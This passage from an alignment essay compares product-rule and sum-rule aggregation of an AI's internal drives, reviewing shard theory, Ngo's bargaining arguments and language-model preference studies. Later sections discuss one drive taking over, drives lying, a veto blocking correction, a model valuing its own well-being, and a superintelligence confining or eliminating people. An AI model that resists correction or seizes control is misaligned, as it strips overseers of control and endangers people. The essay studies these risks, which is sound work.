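Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner introduced in 2022, reaches a similar picture by starting from how training works. When a system earns a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Over time these form "shards", each of which influences decisions in situations like those where it earned rewards. One shard might make a system careful with code, and another might make it considerate toward upset users. Once the system can plan, its shards favor or oppose whole plans,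 and a shard tends to oppose any plan that would remove its own influence. A system that reflected on its values would then arrive at something like a negotiated settlement between shards.

In shard theory, a veto can also fail because a shard is active only in some situations, and a drive can veto a plan only if the agent includes that drive in the product. If the considerate shard responds to upset users but not to blueprints, it has no influence when the system designs a power plant that would destroy those users' homes.

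Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, describes AI systems in similar terms in *Hierarchical Agency*. One part of a system might track helpfulness and another harmlessness, and the whole might change as the parts interact, for instance while the system prepares data for its own further training. He compares this with how people handle inner conflict. Some suppress many of their motives in a sort of "internal dictatorship", while he tries to get his own to cooperate. He would like a mathematical theory that could express what it means for an agent to be kind to its parts, but he knows of none.

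### Bargaining with drives that may lie

The product rule needs each drive's utilities. In 2025, Ngo pointed out that agents can usually learn each other's utilities only by asking, and that the answers may be lies. A drive can gain by lying under the product rule. Suppose two drives with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 divide a day, so that the weaker one gets 10%. If it claims that anything up to 5% of the day is worthless to it, the rule moves its zero point to 5% and gives it 14.5%. Adding utilities is no safer, because a drive can exaggerate the scale of its own.

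Ngo therefore called for procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. His simplest example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. He also wanted procedures that would work for decisions the members hadn't foreseen, since no bargain can list every situation in advance. For a complex agent, he suggested prediction markets to combine the subagents' beliefs, auctions to choose their plans and votes to combine their values.

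The vote he had in mind is the random dictator from bargaining theory, in which each member's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. It gives no drive a veto and, like Thompson sampling, would never pick the promotion in the choice between jobs. Drives might use Nash bargaining to choose a procedure, as Ngo suggests, but that procedure needn't be the product rule.

One critic replied that two merging AIs should want a result that can't be improved for one without hurting the other, and that a weighted sum produces such a result. Ngo answered that reaching it may require one party to decide for both, and a party with that much power has little reason to keep considering the other's interests. Each may prefer to keep some power and accept a less efficient result, as citizens of democracies do. His answer explains why separate agents might avoid merging, but drives in one network are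 already merged.

### How one drive could take over

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters whether or not any of its drives would agree. When reinforcement learning removed "Bob" from the Alice-and-Bob model, no bargain inside the model could prevent it. Ngo raises this objection and answers that, in the long term, AI systems will probably be able to influence their own training. That answer fits poorly with early lock-in, because a drive that forms early has to survive a long period of training before the system could do anything to protect it.

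The agreements also lack an enforcer. Ngo expects later versions of an agent to face heavy pressure to break earlier versions' commitments, especially if the earlier versions were badly mistaken and the commitments turn out to be burdensome. He hopes that self-trust could sustain the agreements, because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has less reason to expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now. This argument is more convincing for successive selves than for rival drives, since a drive that expects to control every future version of the agent doesn't need other drives to keep their promises.

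A commenter proposed that two AIs could enforce an agreement by jointly watching the construction of a successor that runs agreed source code, then handing it all their resources. Ngo thought this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function. If the successor were a neural network that no one could interpret, neither AI could tell what it had agreed to, and a drive inside a network would have the same difficulty.

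A stronger drive might also rewrite a weaker one without deleting it. In Ngo's example, a person who wishes for heaven stops believing in it, and something has to determine what the wish becomes. If the stronger drives direct most of the agent's thinking, they can turn the weaker goal into whichever version interferes with them least.

Another critic of Ngo argued that optimization turns the members of a coalition into components. He compared a highly optimized agent to a Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms so specialized and interdependent that it looks and acts like a single jellyfish. He also observed that the most successful machine learning systems don't look much like coalitions. Ngo conceded that coalitions and ideal single agents become alike at the limit of optimal planning, but he thought that limit was well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

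Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect training to produce a messy mix of drives that only loosely match what the developers wanted. They think that as the system becomes more capable, it will find new ways to satisfy these drives, and that few of those ways will involve people. Yudkowsky has also long argued that an agent whose choices fit no single utility function wastes resources by its own standards, so anything that removes the waste pushes it toward having one. This doesn't require conflict between the drives, since they could become a single maximizer by making contracts with each other, as John and David did over pizza. The resulting utility function can still count every drive, but if it adds them, a weak drive no longer has a veto, and the agent can stop serving it entirely when circumstances change.

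Ngo expects Yudkowsky to say that coalitions break down among agents much smarter than humans. He replies that smarter agents can find more bargains that benefit everyone, and that a capable agent can honor the wishes of its simpler past selves with little effort. He hopes AI systems will treat people the same way, but warns against wishful thinking about it.

Even a bargain that looks stable is at a disadvantage if a takeover can't be undone, because the risk accumulates. If each major update to a system carries a 1% risk that one drive permanently displaces the others, the bargain is more likely than not to be gone after 69 updates. Ngo remarks that dictatorships tend to lose to other countries, but a drive that controls a whole network would face such competition only from other AI systems, so the remark is of limited reassurance.

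### Do language models maximize expected utility?

If a model had one dominant drive, or added its drives together, its choices between lotteries should fit expected utility theory. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for this. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, swapping their order. They fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for noise in the answers.

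More capable models had more orderly preferences. For the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing. The more capable the model, the closer a lottery's fitted utility came to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with the result of a future election. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

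*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

These are close fits, but they don't show whether the models add or multiply. An agent that uses the product rule can also rank outcomes that are certain without cycles. Alice and Bob put California above Boston and Boston above Atlanta, and a fitted utility function would predict those choices perfectly. Gambles for money don't distinguish the rules either if they affect only one drive, because the product rule then ranks them by that drive's expected utility, just as the standard theory does. To tell the rules apart, a lottery has to give different drives what they want in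 different outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues report the average error size over all their lotteries, and a preference for drawing lots in a few conflicts could easily disappear in that average.

It is also uncertain how far models' stated preferences guide what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues mainly asked models what they would prefer instead of observing choices that had consequences. It reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to improve their work and found no reliable effect. Another study compared stated preferences with actual choices and found only moderate coherence. Even a 2025 experiment that claimed to reveal preferences in context used a hypothetical case that the models had no reason to think was real.

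Models are less consistent when they quantify someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The models' answers failed such tests badly enough that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. This is a reason not to rely on a model's estimates of a user's wishes, but it is weak evidence about the model's own drives.

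Even real inconsistency might not come from bargaining. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's logits for the options on a menu as utilities. The main failures came from details that shouldn't matter, and models that were sensitive to the order of the options also tended to be sensitive to which other options were on the menu. Bargaining could also make a choice depend on the other options, as when a hopeless application moved one theory's zero point and changed Abdullah's choice of charity. But a moving zero point wouldn't explain why order matters, so a quirk in how models process menus is the more likely cause.

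### When models have several goals to balance

A more direct approach is to give a model conflicting goals and watch what it does over time. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played each simple text game ten times, for 100 steps each time, and saw a separate reward for each objective at every step.

In one game, the model could divide up to ten units at each step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. It was rewarded for the growth of each total's logarithm, so extra units counted for less as a total rose, and it was penalized for imbalance. Both models often put everything into one total. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from the 11th step it gave all ten to the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second ended at 154. On the last step, it earned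 about 0.9 points for the units it added and lost 460 for imbalance. Keeping the totals level would have earned about a third more from the logarithmic rewards alone.

In another game, the model had to keep two independent levels near 100 while random events disturbed them. Both models could do this with a single level, but with two they often raised one far above its target. In GPT-4o mini's worst published run, one level was almost 11,000 above target by the 99th step, when the model added another 325 units. It earned 325 points for those units and lost about 110,000.

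Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may favor adding rewards together, which often makes it best to pursue one objective and ignore the rest. They propose training models with concave rewards instead. However, adding rewards can't explain these runs, because the totals were disastrous and a model that maximized the sum would have kept the two objectives in balance.

Another of the paper's hypotheses, that models start to imitate their own recent actions, fits better. In one run, GPT-4o mini had instructions to balance the totals, but it divided the units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and stayed at 0–10. The model seems to have continued a pattern of numbers, and there is no sign that one drive overrode another.

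*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) gives no overall failure rates, and some runs went well to the end. It reports that models usually didn't recover once they had slipped into such behavior. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The games couldn't have revealed a veto, because the neglected total started above 100 and could only grow, so it never approached zero. Pihlakas and colleagues plan a game with complementary goods, like left and right shoes. That would come closer to the product rule, because a pile of left shoes would score almost nothing without any right ones.

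### Two signs of a product rule

The most telling evidence of bargaining would be a strict preference for a lottery over each of its outcomes. Suppose one of a model's options is more honest but less kind, and another is kinder but less honest. A researcher could ask the model to choose between the two options, then between each option and a coin toss that picks one of them. An agent with a product rule might rank the toss first, as in the earlier choice between two cities.

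An apparent violation of the independence axiom wouldn't by itself show that an agent multiplies its drives. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) discusses the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that most theorists read as such a violation. The philosopher Isaac Levi showed that the pattern can also arise in an agent that satisfies independence but can't compare every pair of options. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on four axioms, including independence, and the same caution would apply to a model that failed the independence test.

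A model might likewise choose the coin toss because it can't rank the options, or because it has learned that tossing a coin is fair. Changing the odds would help separate these explanations. If two drives with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have incompatible goals, the product rule favors 90/10 odds, while a model trained to prefer fair procedures should choose an even toss. Researchers could also look for a reversal like the one in Alice and Bob's case, where their preferred fallback city changed once the chance of California passed one in eight. Given the weights and utilities, the product rule predicts where the reversal should occur.

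Another sign would be resistance that rises steeply as one value nears zero. In the table, a strong drive has a weight of 0.99 and a utility close to 1, and a weak drive has a weight of 0.01. The table shows how much of the strong drive's utility the agent would give up for one small unit of the weak drive's utility.

| Weak drive's utility | Product rule | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
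| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

As with the Kelly bettor, a single logarithmic utility function would also produce rising resistance. That makes rising resistance weak evidence of bargaining unless the agent also prefers lotteries.

Mazeika and colleagues found something that resembles this pattern. When they asked models about different quantities of a good, such as a number of lives saved, the utility of $N$ units often closely followed

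$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

On this curve, each halving of the quantity lowers utility by the same amount. If a model added up such utilities for several goods, it would in effect multiply their quantities, each raised to the power of that good's $a$. But each outcome in the experiment contained only one kind of good, so the results don't show how models combine goods. The curve might also reflect how models handle numbers. The fitted utilities depend on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, so a logarithm could mean only that models distinguish 10 from 20 about as reliably as 100 from 200.

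No one appears to have tested a trained model for either sign of a product rule. A test would first need a way to identify the model's drives and estimate their utilities. The model's output alone isn't enough for this, because any output distribution can arise from infinitely many different sets of drives.

### What a veto would protect

Even a working veto would protect a drive only as the system represents it. Suppose training gives a system a drive that responds to signs of human happiness, such as smiles and grateful messages. The drive's utility might be 1 in a world of thriving people and 0.9 in a world of convincing simulations. Because 0.9 is far from zero, the veto would not apply, and with a weight of 0.01 the drive would lose to any plan that replaced the people with simulations and raised the strong drive's utility by slightly more than 0.1%.

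Yudkowsky and Soares use sweeteners to illustrate the danger of substitutes. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and supplies almost no energy. Giving the taste a veto would not have prevented this substitution, because no other drive overrode it.

The product rule also protects harmful drives as firmly as good ones. Suppose a system has a main drive with a weight of 0.98, a concern for people with a weight of 0.01, and a drive to dominate people with a weight of 0.01. Each drive gets a utility of 1 from its own favorite outcome and 0 from the others' favorites. If these are the only outcomes, the product rule picks a lottery in which the harmful drive's favorite outcome has a 1% chance. The sum rule would always pick the main drive's favorite. Using the product rule to guarantee a minimum for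 the concern for people therefore gives the same guarantee to any other drive that training has left in the system.

A veto could also block correction. Mazeika and colleagues described to models futures in which one of the model's current preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to show a stronger link between how strongly they held the preference and how much they disliked the future. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. But suppose an agent had a drive to keep its current values, and that drive had a veto and gave correction a utility of zero. The agent would then reject any plan certain to lead to correction, however small the drive's weight. The same study found that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of an average middle-class American, and a veto would protect that preference too.

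### Would a slight concern for people be enough?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that an AI system that took control might well care about people a little, as people do about many weaker creatures. A little might be enough, because sparing people would use a very small share of a very advanced civilization's resources. Soares has replied that caring about people in the way they would want is very specific, and that a drive merely similar to it would probably prefer something other than living people who run their own lives.

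Yudkowsky has argued against the related idea that an AI with the whole solar system at its disposal would leave Earth alone. Earth intercepts about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light. The same share of a \$170 billion fortune is about \$77, and a billionaire doesn't give a stranger \$77 just because he can afford it. This argument applies to an AI that has vast resources but no concern for humans, while Christiano's case depends on the AI having at least slight concern.

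Suppose a dominant drive's utility is the share of sunlight it controls, and sparing people means giving up Earth's share. A concern for people has a utility of 1 if they survive and 0 if they don't. Under the sum rule, the agent spares them if the concern's weight is above about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. Under the product rule, any positive weight is enough. If a floor of 0.001 replaces the zero, the weight has to exceed about $6.5 \times 10^{-11}$. So when the dominant drive has to give up this little to satisfy a concern, adding protects the concern almost as well as multiplying, provided that the two utilities have comparable scales under the sum rule.

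The rules differ more if the concern's utility equals people's share of the sunlight, so that it keeps rising as they get more. The sum rule then gives people nothing unless the concern outweighs the dominant drive. The product rule gives them a share equal to the concern's weight, so a weight of one billionth would give them about 2.2 times as much light as Earth receives now.

Sunlight may not be the dominant drive's main loss from keeping people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people left free could build a rival superintelligence, which would threaten the first one. Suppose that risk lowered the dominant drive's expected utility by 1%. A concern only for people's survival would then need a weight of about 0.01 to keep them alive under the sum rule, or about 0.0015 under the product rule with a floor of 0.001. An exact veto would still require the agent to keep people alive,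 but the agent could remove most of the risk by confining them, which would not lower a score based only on survival.
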